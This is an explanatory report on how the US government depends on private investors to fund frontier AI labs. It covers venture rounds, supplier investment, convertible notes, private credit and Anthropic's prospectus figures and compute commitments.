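# How Governments Depend on Private Investors for Frontier AI

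## What does it mean for a government to depend on investors for frontier AI?

Frontier AI means, roughly as defined in *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The paper is a discussion paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. A model that led the field two years ago no longer counts, so a state that wants frontier AI has to keep obtaining new models. Companies make these models by training, a long computation over very large amounts of data. Training takes compute: specialised chips, the data centres that hold them and the electricity that powers them. Running a finished model for its users takes additional compute. A company that trains frontier models is called a frontier lab, whether it is independent or part of a larger firm.

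In the United States, private companies do nearly all frontier AI work, and private investors pay for most of it. Technologies with military uses have usually developed differently. CNAS gives the example of nuclear energy. European academics supplied the first ideas, the US government built the bomb through the Manhattan Project, and private firms could enter the field only after the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Bowne (2023) similarly writes in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* that the federal government funded the development of most military technology to meet security needs, while commercial industry pays for most AI and aims it at civilian customers.

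The main actors are five companies and the US government. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and has filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, according to the investment researchers at PitchBook (2026). Anthropic, founded in 2021, makes the Claude models and sold shares to the public in November 2026. Google trains the Gemini models, designs its own chips, runs its own data centres and invests in Anthropic. SpaceX, the rocket company, trains models through its xAI division. It also rents compute to Anthropic, its competitor, under agreements worth up to $120.5 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Nvidia designs the chips that much of the industry uses to train its models. The US government buys from the labs, sets rules for them and controls the export of advanced chips.

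### Why governments call AI a strategic asset

In ordinary political use, a strategic asset is something a state considers necessary to its security or its standing against rivals. American officials now talk about AI in these terms. The government's AI website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, describes the country as "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" and predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and security benefits. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), credits the American lead to "the enormous talent and innovation of our AI industry" and to light regulation. Officials therefore treat what private firms produce as a national asset, even though the nation does not own it. *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic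 Asset* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes advanced AI as having crossed a threshold from commercial software to a technology that people view as a national asset.

The label is easy to hand out, and lobbyists like it. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, proposed a stricter meaning, in the form of a product:

Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

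Importance is the economic or military usefulness of the asset. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, so the buyer and seller, left to themselves, produce too much or too little of the asset. Nationalization here means the degree to which nations are rivals for those outside effects, not state ownership. Because the factors are multiplied, a low value for any of them lowers the total. Machine guns matter a great deal to an army, but many firms make them, so they don't need a head of government's attention. Even nuclear weapons can score low, because they already belong to states, which weigh the consequences themselves.

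Frontier AI is close to the opposite case. Firms and their investors decide how much of it to build, and they bear only part of the consequences. Ding and Dafoe expected private investors to have trouble capturing most of the gains from AI because the benefits spread widely and arrive slowly. That would normally lead to too little investment, but investors have been much more eager than the argument suggests. Still, they invest based on the returns they expect, and there is no reason for that amount to match what a state would spend on its own security.

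### How a company raises money

A company can fund itself with what its customers pay. If it needs more, it goes to the capital market, where companies sell shares or borrow. A share is part ownership of the company and carries no promise of repayment, so the buyer makes money only if the company pays out profits or the share rises in value.

Venture capital is money that investors give young private companies in return for shares. Suppose an investor pays $10 million for a tenth of a start-up, which values the whole company at $100 million. If another firm later buys the start-up for $1 billion, the investor receives $100 million, but if the start-up fails, the investor gets nothing. Later private funding rounds work the same way, with larger sums and other buyers, including sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds.

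AI developers' suppliers also invest in them. Alongside its public share sale, Anthropic raised $26 billion privately from a group that included Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Amazon, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). These six companies all sell chips or computing services. Google, Microsoft and Amazon are hyperscalers, companies that run very large cloud data centres. When a supplier funds a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products, the arrangement is called circular financing. It can be sensible, since the supplier knows the business well, but outsiders can then infer less from the supplier's sales about what end users will pay.

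Unlike shares, debt must be repaid on a schedule, however the borrower's business is doing. Labs can also use borrowed money without being the borrower. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by the financial commentator capefearadvisors, describes a company with about $35 billion of debt that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom guarantees, or backstops, $29 billion of that debt, meaning it has promised to pay if the company cannot.

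The last route is a public listing, or IPO, in which a company first sells shares to anyone who wants them, and the shares then trade on an exchange. Anthropic's IPO brought in $81.3 billion, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026), and SpaceX had raised $85.7 billion a few months earlier. The company may not receive all of this money. Israel National News reports that about 956 million of the 980 million shares in Anthropic's offering were new. Earlier shareholders sold the rest and received the money for them. In every later trade on the exchange, one investor pays another, so a fall in the share price takes no cash from the company. But it does reduce what the company can raise from each new share it sells.

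All of these investors and lenders compare what a lab offers with what they could earn elsewhere. The return they require before they will invest or lend is the lab's cost of capital, and it rises when they become nervous.

### The chain of dependence

The dependence starts when a state wants a capability that others build. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), it directs the rapid adoption of the most advanced models from multiple vendors and drives the construction of high-security computing facilities to run future systems. These facilities are for running models, which the vendors supply. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads the memorandum and the executive order of the same week as a turn towards a more custodial stance, after a period in which the administration had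 given technology firms a fairly free hand. A government that takes this stance still needs others to build the models.

The firms that supply the models must spend before they earn. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) explains that a lab has to book much of its computing capacity years ahead, without knowing how much its customers will use. Under such a contract, called a compute commitment, the lab often owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity. A lab can hardly wait for the revenue before it buys compute. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus, as quoted and summarised in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026), that without enough compute it may be unable to train competitive models, and that no training run is certain to succeed.

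A lab needs new money less urgently than its headline losses suggest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that Anthropic had $131 billion in hand before its listing and that its cash flow was positive in the first half of 2026. But it also had $895.4 billion of compute commitments, with about $70 billion due within twelve months, according to News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). That $70 billion is slightly more than a full year's revenue at the company's third-quarter rate. A lab in this position can survive a bad quarter in the markets, but to keep expanding for a decade it needs either enormous revenue growth or continued funding from investors.

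Investors fund AI companies only while they expect a return. In May 2026 private investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion. PitchBook calculated that this price made sense if the company reached $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030, five to seven times its third-quarter pace, with a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service) of 40% to 50%. The margin was then about 44%. If it fell below 35%, by the same calculation, the company would lose 70% to 81% of its fair value. A drop of nine or ten percentage points in gross margin would therefore wipe out most of what investors had paid for, even if the models were as good as before. A model's usefulness to an army affects this valuation only through the revenue it brings in.

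Labs know that investors' money is conditional. When Anthropic announced in June 2026 that it had submitted draft papers for a stock market listing, it added, in standard but accurate legal language, that the share sale would "depend on market conditions and other factors".

### Using a product, depending on a firm, depending on its investors

People often confuse these relations. A tax office that drafts letters with a chatbot is using a product. If the chatbot disappeared, the office could switch to a rival or to an open-weight model, which anyone may download and run, and its letters would be slightly delayed.

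A government begins to depend on a firm when switching to another would be slow or harmful. The dispute between the US government and Anthropic in early 2026 involved this kind of dependence. Built In's *What Happens When Private AI Becomes National Infrastructure?* (2026) describes frontier models as private assets, built with shareholders' capital, that governments also use as strategic tools, and attributes the dispute to this dual role. A developer may want to forbid certain uses, such as domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and a government may regard such limits as a defect in its supply. Investors have little to do with this conflict, which would be the same if the lab had all the money it wanted. The natural protection is a second supplier, which the June memorandum's preference for multiple vendors provides.

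A second supplier protects a government much less against a loss of funding than against a dispute with one lab, because the suppliers raise money from the same capital market. PitchBook expected Anthropic's disclosed margin to become the benchmark for pricing OpenAI's shares, and it expected bad news in either company's prospectus to count immediately against the other. Contracts with both labs therefore don't protect a government if investors lose confidence in the whole industry.

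A government can depend on a company's investors even if they don't control the company. Under the structure in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and the business partners who have invested mostly hold non-voting shares. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must by law balance its shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Its investors therefore cannot easily give it orders, but they can decline to buy the next batch of shares, which is the power that matters most to a government worried about its supply of frontier AI.

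A workable test for dependence on investors is whether the government could still obtain frontier AI, in time and at a bearable cost, if they stopped funding it. If it could not, it depends on them rather than merely benefiting from their money, even if it has contracts with many vendors.

The case of a rayon manufacturer shows why the test should include time. In November 1988 the American company Avtex announced that it was closing because of foreign competition. It turned out to be the only producer of a rayon fibre used in missiles and rockets. As Ding and Dafoe recount, the government could have certified other sources, and engineers could have adapted other fibres, but either would have taken longer than the remaining stock of rayon would last. Officials and the aerospace industry negotiated a deal to keep Avtex open. Buying from an American supplier had not protected the government.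 Avtex was failing because its sales were uncompetitive, not because it lacked investors, but the Pentagon would have had the same problem in either case.

How much a government depends on investors for frontier AI is largely determined by whether it wants to keep an existing model running or train a new one. Running an existing model requires compute and some staff, and a rich government could probably pay for both. Training next year's model takes weeks or months if the chips are already in place, but a government without them would have to compete for capacity that labs reserve years in advance. It would also have to pay the costs that investors had been covering.

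A frontier lab depends on investors more than an established arms maker does, to the extent that the lab's spending exceeds its income. Lockheed Martin has shareholders too, but its income comes from sales, and the government pays directly for much of the development, so it would still build aircraft if its share price halved. Labs also differ in how much they need investors. Google can pay for much of its AI from the profits of its other businesses, whereas Anthropic says in its prospectus, as quoted by Financial Express, that many of its rivals have "significantly greater financial resources". A government that could make do with Google's models would depend less on new outside investment but more on Google.

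## Why do investors, not governments, pay for frontier AI?

Governments paid first for most of the technologies that officials now compare with AI. *The AI Grand Bargain* (Buchanan and Collins, 2025) lists nuclear weapons and power, space travel, stealth systems, personal computing and the internet as inventions that came directly from US government programmes or relied on large amounts of public money. Private investors had little prospect of a return. An atomic bomb has no private customers, and in 1961 no company could have earned its money back by flying to the Moon. The internet grew out of ARPANET, which the Defense Department's research agency funded from the late 1960s. Companies began to make serious money from the internet about 25 years later.

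Private funding of something a state badly wants is not new. Private companies planned and built most of the American railways in the 1800s, while the government supplied laws, permits and safety rules, as Buchanan and Collins point out. The government also supplied a good deal of free land. But the officials who now write AI policy grew up with government funding as the model.

### The falling federal share of research

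In 1964, during the Moon programme, the federal government paid for 67% of all research and development (R&D) in the United States. By 2022 it paid for 18% and business paid for 75%, according to *Long-Term Trends Show Decline in Federally Funded R&D* (2025) from NCSES, the federal statistical office for science and engineering. Over the same period, federally funded R&D fell from 1.86% of gross domestic product (GDP) to 0.63%. NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026) estimates that federally funded R&D was still 0.63% of GDP in 2024, while business-funded R&D was 2.54%.

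The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Research and Development Funding and Performance* (2022) attributes the shift toward private research funding to faster growth in business R&D. Federal R&D also grew, by about 2.1% a year after inflation between 1955 and 2020, but the economy grew faster, so federal R&D fell as a share of national income.

The starting year also matters a lot, because measured from 1953 instead of the 1964 peak, the shift from federal to business R&D is mostly due to business growth. Federal R&D was 0.71% of GDP in 1953, only slightly above today's level, while business R&D has more than quadrupled as a share of GDP since then. The 1964 peak was unusual, and the National Science Board's *Discovery* (2025) attributes it partly to the surge in spending on space.

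Business became the largest funder of U.S. R&D in 1980, decades before anyone needed a billion dollars to train a model, so no president or Congress had to decide that AI should be private. The information industry, where AI developed, was already funding its own R&D, as the National Science Board's figures for 2022 show. That industry, which includes software publishers and data hosting companies, performed $182 billion of R&D that year, and the federal government paid for $176 million, about a tenth of one percent. Aerospace manufacturers performed $35.4 billion, and the federal government paid for $18.9 billion. The federal government still funds R&D heavily in industries where it is a main customer, and it was never a main customer for search engines or social networks.

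### OpenAI turns to investors

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a non-profit research lab. They believed that progress depended mainly on top researchers' ideas and less on supercomputers. Donors could pay for such a lab. OpenAI (2024) puts their cash gifts at $137 million, and cloud companies added computing credits and discounts worth about $100 million.

Then the researchers found that the most impressive AI systems also used the most compute. In 2019 OpenAI estimated that it would need to raise about $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence, which it defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. That was more than seventy times the cash its donors had given.

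OpenAI competed with corporate labs, many of which belonged to companies with large cloud businesses and did not pay market rates for server time (Fortune, 2019). Elon Musk, its biggest initial donor, had reduced his commitment in early 2018 and left the board.

In March 2019 OpenAI created a company under the non-profit's control and offered investors a share of its profits, up to a limit. For the first investors, OpenAI set the limit at 100 times their money (OpenAI, 2019). Someone who put in $10 million could get back at most $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. The company raised just over $100 million in its first round and then $1 billion from Microsoft.

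OpenAI wrote its fuller account in December 2024, when it wanted to replace this structure with ordinary shares and had good reason to present investors as necessary. But OpenAI had already mentioned "billions of dollars" for compute and talented staff in its 2019 announcement, and Fortune's reporting from that year matches this. Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions government funding as an option.

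The $10 billion estimate turned out to be far too low. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, reportedly cost over $100 million to develop (Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2025, *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure*). That is most of the cash the donors gave over several years. OpenAI later said that making its services broadly available required hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually require trillions.

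### Why investors were willing

Buchanan and Collins, who both worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, argue that private investors funded AI because it attracted customers early. AI companies quickly found huge numbers of users, their revenues rose steeply, and they could promise to automate valuable work such as coding, whereas nuclear weapons and space flight had no immediate commercial use. Investors therefore funded AI on a scale that only a government could have managed in the past. AI also runs in cloud data centres, which private companies already knew how to build and the government did not.

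This explanation is convincing for the years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, but it explains earlier investment less well. Microsoft was not responding to commercial demand when it committed its $1 billion, because OpenAI had no product. In the same year, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in an interview quoted by CNAS that the company had "no current plans to make revenue" and would one day ask a generally intelligent system how to earn a return.

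Early investors could bet on an unlikely success because the first steps were cheap. A hundred million dollars is a normal sum for venture capital, and Microsoft could easily have absorbed a billion-dollar loss. By 2020 OpenAI had to show that its technology could earn revenue before it could raise more, so it built its first product. Each round of spending produced a result that helped persuade investors to fund the next, larger round. The Manhattan Project could not have raised money this way, because it had nothing to sell until a bomb worked and would have had only one customer after that.

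Buchanan and Collins are content to leave the funding of AI to private investors. They call the sufficiency of private capital "wonderful for taxpayers" and ask the government for things that money alone cannot buy quickly, such as permits for power lines, visas for foreign scientists and protection against foreign spies. Their main example is power, for which they cite an estimate by Anthropic that AI in the United States would need 50 gigawatts of new generating capacity by 2028, roughly what Argentina uses. The article discloses that Buchanan advises Anthropic, which would benefit from this kind of help, but the companies' published spending supports the claim about who funds AI.

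### The public money that came first

One objection is that the public did pay for AI, but earlier. Taufer and colleagues, writing for the Computing Research Association, trace federal support for the field to the 1950s. Their best example is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for successful actions. All the major AI systems now use it. Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton received the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, in 2025 for developing it, and grants from the National Science Foundation had supported Barto's research. Buchanan and Collins concede that AI has roots in government-funded science and still benefits from it.

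The research statistics support the objection too. From 1953 to 2012 the federal government paid for most of the country's basic research, which is done for knowledge without a particular application in mind. It was still the largest funder in 2024, paying for 40% while business paid for 34%, according to the National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026). But basic research made up only 15% of all American R&D. Two-thirds was experimental development, in which companies turn existing knowledge into products, and business pays for nearly all of that.

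The US government also supports the hardware. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised over $280 billion to expand chip manufacturing and research in critical technologies. Tax law helps less visibly by letting companies deduct the cost of chips and servers at once instead of over the years they use them. At the 21% federal corporate tax rate, a profitable company that buys $100 billion of equipment can cut that year's tax bill by up to $21 billion. Because the company will have less to deduct later, the tax break works mostly like an interest-free loan from the Treasury. The benefit is large for a profitable company like Google but small at first for a lab that makes no profit.

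Taufer and colleagues are academics asking for more federal research money, and their paper acknowledges a National Science Foundation grant. But their history is sound, and it gives the public a fair claim to some say over the results. Past grants, such as the one Barto spent in the 1990s, do little to reduce a government's present dependence on investors because they cannot pay for new training runs.

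### Could a state pay?

The best available measure of what AI now costs is capital spending, the money companies put into long-lived assets such as data centres and their chips. CNAS reports that early in 2026 the big American hyperscalers planned to spend $660 billion. By the end of October, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft alone planned to spend $720 billion to $740 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). These four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

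Counts that include more companies come closer to $1 trillion. *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026), a German stock market analysis, also lists Oracle, SpaceX and the cloud companies CoreWeave and Nebius, which brings the total to about $973 billion, though the companies' financial years do not quite match. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports a Bank of America estimate of up to $1,163 billion for the hyperscalers in 2027.

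Most of this money has come from the companies' existing businesses rather than from new investors. Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations generated, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). Cash from those operations could therefore cover about 86% of the spending. Advertisers, shoppers and software customers supplied that cash, and shareholders have so far let the companies spend it on AI instead of paying it out.

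The table compares these sums with what governments have spent. The figures for the Manhattan Project, Apollo, federal AI research and the defence budget are rounded from commonly cited totals. The conversion to today's money is rough because it uses consumer prices, which have not changed at the same rate as the prices of steel beams or rockets. The shares for current spending assume an American GDP of about $32 trillion.

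| Spending | Today's money | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, whole cost | about $35 billion | about 0.4% in its peak year |
| Apollo programme, whole cost | about $260 billion | about 0.4% in its peak year |
| Federal AI research, per year | a few billion dollars | about 0.01% |
| Federal R&D in all fields, 2024 | $194 billion | 0.6% |
| Federal R&D if it had its 1964 share of GDP | about $600 billion a year | 1.86% |
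| Hyperscalers' plans for 2026, early in the year | $660 billion | 2.1% |
| Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, 2026 plans in October | $720–740 billion | 2.3% |
| Eight technology companies, 2026 plans | about $973 billion | 3.0% |
| Hyperscalers in 2027, Bank of America estimate | up to $1,163 billion | 3.6% |
| US defence budget, 2026 | about $900 billion | 2.8% |

Four companies plan to spend about twenty times as much in one year as the Manhattan Project cost in total. Even if the federal government spent the same share of GDP on research as it did in 1964, its entire research budget, including medicine and space, would be smaller than these companies' capital spending.

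But a government that wanted frontier AI would not have to match all of this spending. Much of the new capacity serves ordinary cloud customers, and some of Amazon's money goes into warehouses. The cost of one frontier lab is a better guide. Anthropic's compute commitments for the next twelve months, about $70 billion, are twice the cost of the Manhattan Project but only 0.2% of American GDP and about 8% of the defence budget. Part of that compute serves paying customers whom a state project would not have. The United States could afford a frontier lab, and probably several. The burden would be much greater for a medium-sized country, since $70 billion is nearly Britain's entire defence budget.

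It is more doubtful whether Congress would vote the money. It has raised research spending quickly before, from 0.71% of GDP in 1953 to 1.86% in 1964. But by 1978, after the Moon landings had succeeded, the share had fallen to 1.04%. The Congressional Research Service notes that federal R&D funding also fell for three years running between 2011 and 2014, by $8.6 billion in all. Investors are fickle, but a public project would risk losing its funding if Congress changed its priorities.

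Congress's recent record on AI is mixed. It passed the CHIPS and Science Act, but it has to authorise a programme and then appropriate the money separately. Taufer and colleagues describe two much smaller AI programmes that had not completed both steps by 2025. One would give researchers access to compute and data, and the other would support AI for science and security at the Department of Energy. Private money probably makes such votes harder to win, since a legislator can reasonably ask why taxpayers should pay for what shareholders are already funding. Supporters of larger public projects, which a later section examines, have to answer that question.

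Even if Congress funded frontier AI, agencies would be poorly placed to spend the money well. Bowne surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI companies, who saw the Defense Department as an attractive customer despite its contracting rules. Bowne ranks those rules among the biggest obstacles to working with the department. The companies wanted contracts that the department would award promptly and that they could adjust as the work went on. Buchanan and Collins add that many of the hundreds of AI experts hired by the Biden administration have since been fired or have left. The wider labour market also makes it harder for agencies to hire, as the share of new AI PhDs who took jobs in industry rose from 41% in 2011 to 71% in 2022, according to Taufer and colleagues.

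An agency can pay companies to do the work. DuPont, General Electric and Chrysler all worked on the Manhattan Project, and aerospace companies still do most of their research with federal money. Contracting would solve much of the staffing problem, but not the problem of speed. Chip designers release a new generation roughly every year, and the five companies in PYMNTS's count more than doubled their quarterly spending within a year. If a government took two years to approve and award a contract for a training cluster, and insisted on the chips it had originally specified, the cluster would be out of date before it was switched on.

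## Where does the money come from, and on what terms?

Private investors can commit money faster than a government agency can award a contract, but what they expect in return depends on the kind of funding they provide. A lab typically starts with venture capital. It then takes investment from the companies that sell it compute, borrows once it has customers or a guarantor, and finally sells shares to the public. Lenders, unlike shareholders, can demand repayment and, in many deals, take the chips if the borrower defaults. A government that relies on a lab therefore has reason to care how the lab raised its money as well as how much.

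### Venture capital

A young lab has little that a bank would accept as collateral, so it sells shares. Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back before the founders and employees receive anything from a sale of the company. Suppose a fund pays $100 million for a tenth of a lab on these terms. If another company buys the lab for $5 billion, the fund takes its tenth, $500 million. If the lab sells for $60 million, the fund takes all of it. If the lab closes with nothing left, the fund loses its $100 million and cannot demand repayment.

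Most disappointments are milder: the lab still works and still needs money, but investors think it is worth less than they had hoped. Investors who put $10 billion into a lab they value at $90 billion beforehand get 10% of it. If they value it at only $40 billion, they get 20%, which leaves the founders and earlier investors with a smaller share. A lab that has raised money only by selling shares can survive several bad years this way, as long as someone will still buy new shares.

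Venture funds expect many of their investments to fail and a few to pay for the rest, which suits a business where a training run may not work. But few have more than several billion dollars to spend across all their companies. Larger rounds need larger investors, such as asset managers, technology groups and the Gulf states' sovereign wealth funds. These investors can negotiate conditions. When the Japanese group SoftBank agreed to lead a funding round of up to $40 billion for OpenAI in 2025, it kept the right to reduce the total to $20 billion if OpenAI did not complete its corporate restructuring by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October.

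### Cloud and chip suppliers

A supplier has an extra reason to invest in a lab, because the lab will spend much of the money on the supplier's products. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build*, Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and promised up to $15 billion more, subject to conditions. Google has invested about $23 billion and promised another $20 billion if Anthropic meets performance targets. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon through 2036 and $114.5 billion with Google through 2033. Its minimum purchases from Amazon will be more than three times Amazon's investment, even if Amazon invests everything it has promised. Amazon's profit will be smaller than these purchases, because it has to build and power the data centres.

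The cloud companies also sell Claude. A business can buy it through its existing Amazon, Google or Microsoft account, and the cloud company keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. These sales grew from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to nearly half in the first six months of 2026. Mainly because of these fees, Anthropic's costs for sales, marketing and partnerships rose from $120 million to $3.2 billion in a year. Amazon and Google earn money from renting computing power to Anthropic and from selling Claude, and they also own shares in the company. They sell competing models as well. Anthropic tells investors that the cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms and could favour their own products.

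If the lab does poorly, a supplier that has invested in it loses money on its shares and may lose orders too. But the supplier still has its data centres, which it can rent to someone else if there is demand, and it can withhold any instalment whose conditions the lab has not met. The lab is in a worse position because it can lose both funding and compute if it falls out with the supplier.

OpenAI relied on similar deals in 2025. Computing's *IMF* lists a $100 billion investment that Nvidia announced that September, along with a letter of intent to supply hardware that would draw ten gigawatts of power. OpenAI also agreed to buy six gigawatts of chips from AMD and made a chip deal with Broadcom that the Financial Times estimated could cost $350 billion to $500 billion. Reports valued a cloud contract with Oracle at $300 billion, which neither company had confirmed at the time. Totals like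 these are a poor guide to how much money a lab has, because a letter of intent usually doesn't bind anyone to the full amount, and OpenAI would be the one paying in all but one of these deals.

### Convertible notes

A convertible note is a loan that the lender can swap for shares. If the lab does well, the lender swaps the note for shares and benefits from the gain. If it does badly, the lender can keep the note and claim repayment ahead of every shareholder. The lab gets the money before it has to agree on an exact valuation, and usually pays less interest than on an ordinary loan. In exchange, it may have to repay the note when it can least afford to.

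At the end of June 2026 Anthropic owed Amazon $6.2 billion in convertible notes, as Hindustan Times reports, and it could draw up to another $77 billion from Amazon, Broadcom and Google. Part of this probably overlaps with the investments Amazon and Google have promised, so adding the figures together could count some money twice.

These notes can make a company record a loss when its value rises. Suppose a lender holds a $1 billion note that it can swap for shares at a price that values the lab at $100 billion. If the lab's value rises to $300 billion, those shares are worth about $3 billion. Under the accounting treatment Anthropic uses, the lab has to record the $2 billion increase in what it owes the lender as a loss, even though no cash has left the company. If the lab's value fell back to $100 billion, it would record a $2 billion gain.

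### Bonds and private credit

A bond is a loan that investors can trade. The holder receives interest and then the original sum, but gets nothing extra if the borrower's products are very successful. Bondholders therefore care mostly about whether the borrower can pay. If the borrower misses a payment, they can sue, negotiate new terms or push it into bankruptcy. Lenders with a claim on particular assets can also seize those assets.

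The hyperscalers are the largest borrowers in AI. Their bond sales passed $100 billion in 2025, and most of the bonds run for more than five years, according to *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* by the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks. *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (Stan, 2026) reports that by October 2026 hyperscalers were issuing 10% of the world's investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider relatively safe, up from less than 1% in 2024. They borrow because their profits no longer cover what they are building. In the third quarter, Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on equipment and buildings, while its operations brought in $42.3 billion. With $265.1 billion in cash and securities, it could continue at this rate for years, but few of its competitors could.

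*Financing the AI boom*, a BIS bulletin from January 2026, forecast that private credit would supply a rapidly growing part of this debt. Private credit consists of loans that investment funds negotiate directly with borrowers, outside the banks and the bond market. The funds often lend to a separate company that owns a data centre, so the debt does not appear as ordinary borrowing in the accounts of the technology company that uses the data centre.

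Some borrowers pay much higher interest than others. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one step below investment grade, and that its junior debt, which it repays after its other debt, trades at a yield of about 8.5%. A yield is the annual return for someone who buys the debt today. The yield on some bonds of CoreWeave, a cloud company with about $50 billion of debt, recently approached 18%, according to the conservative columnist Daniel Horowitz. A company that borrowed $10 billion would pay about $850 million a year in interest at the first rate and about $1.8 billion at the second.

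A lab with a middling credit rating can borrow more cheaply with a guarantee from a financially stronger company. Broadcom provides one for the $35 billion deal described earlier, in which Anthropic leases Google's chips. Broadcom announced another such deal, worth $63 billion, on the day Anthropic published its prospectus. Hindustan Times also describes a $60 billion package in preparation for Anthropic and other companies. Banks would arrange $42 billion of senior debt, and the investment firm Blackstone would lead $18 billion of junior debt. Junior lenders charge more interest because they are repaid only after the senior lenders. If the borrowers failed and the lenders recovered only $45 billion, the senior lenders would get all $42 billion back and the junior lenders would share the remaining $3 billion.

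If Anthropic stopped paying its rent in such a deal, the lenders could take the chips and ask Broadcom to cover any shortfall. They want Broadcom's guarantee because chips lose value quickly as better ones appear. The guarantee protects the lenders, but it does not ensure that Anthropic, or a government that uses Claude, keeps access to the chips.

Contractors build data centres and rent them to the hyperscalers under long contracts, many of which let the tenant leave early. If the tenant leaves, the contractor still has to repay the loan it took out to build. Fortune (2026) quotes the BIS's annual report as saying that such deals are "typically poorly disclosed" and that companies may have pledged the same asset several times. Two lenders could then each believe they have the right to seize the same building. A government might not be able to find out from public documents who would control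 its supplier's data centre after a default.

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, giving outsiders their first detailed look at the finances of an independent frontier lab. By the end of June, the company had raised $141.1 billion since its founding. It held $112.4 billion in cash and similar assets and $19.3 billion in short-term investments. Mowshowitz quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis, which subtracted these holdings from the total raised, concluded that Anthropic had used up only $9.4 billion, and called this probably the most efficient growth of any business in history. The subtraction is correct, but the result is a poor guide to what a frontier lab costs to run from now on, because most of the compute Anthropic has ordered has yet to arrive.

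The table shows how a company that nearly broke even on its operations reported a loss of $80.7 billion. The figures come from Hindustan Times and Financial Express, except for the two approximate ones, which were calculated by subtraction.

| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.3 |
| Compute and infrastructure | −8.95 |
| All other operating costs | about −8.0 |
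| **Operating loss** | **−0.7** |
| Change in value of convertible notes and similar instruments | −72.4 |
| Other items outside operations | about −7.6 |
| **Net loss** | **−80.7** |

About 90% of the net loss is the accounting effect described above. Investors decided that Anthropic was worth far more, so the notes they could swap for its shares became far more valuable too. The same charge was $1 billion in 2023, $5.4 billion in 2024 and $34.3 billion in 2025. Mowshowitz recommends treating the notes as if the holders had already swapped them for shares, which is sensible for judging whether the company is running out of money. The swap will still leave the other shareholders with a smaller part of the company.

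In the first half of 2025 Anthropic spent twice its revenue on compute, but a year later it spent 55% of its revenue. The company made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter of 2026, after a loss of about $1.7 billion in the first. Over those two quarters, its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used. On these numbers, Anthropic needed investors only to fund the expansion it had already ordered.

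The New York Times counted agreements worth up to $807 billion for compute, chips and data centres over the coming decade, according to The Indian Express. Only part of this is a fixed obligation. The higher figure given earlier, $895.4 billion, dates from the listing a few weeks later.

| Agreement | Amount | Must Anthropic pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Google, through 2033 | at least $114.5 billion | Largely yes, whether or not it uses the capacity |
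| Amazon, through 2036 | at least $110 billion | Largely yes, whether or not it uses the capacity |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | Largely yes, whether or not it uses the capacity |
| SpaceX's AI division | up to $120.5 billion | Either side can cancel at 90 days' notice after initial periods ending in early 2027 |
| Everything else in the count | about $417 billion | Partly; some costs depend on how much capacity suppliers deliver |
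| **Total** | **up to $807 billion** | |

The minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft add up to $269.4 billion, a third of the total. The SpaceX agreements make up another 15%, and Anthropic can get out of them fairly easily, which limits its financial risk. But SpaceX can cancel too, which makes Anthropic's supply of compute less secure. The remaining half is harder to classify. Anthropic also estimates that it will pay $125 billion to $150 billion for more of Google's specialised AI chips, which Google and other providers are to deliver between 2028 and 2031. It is unclear whether the New York Times included this sum.

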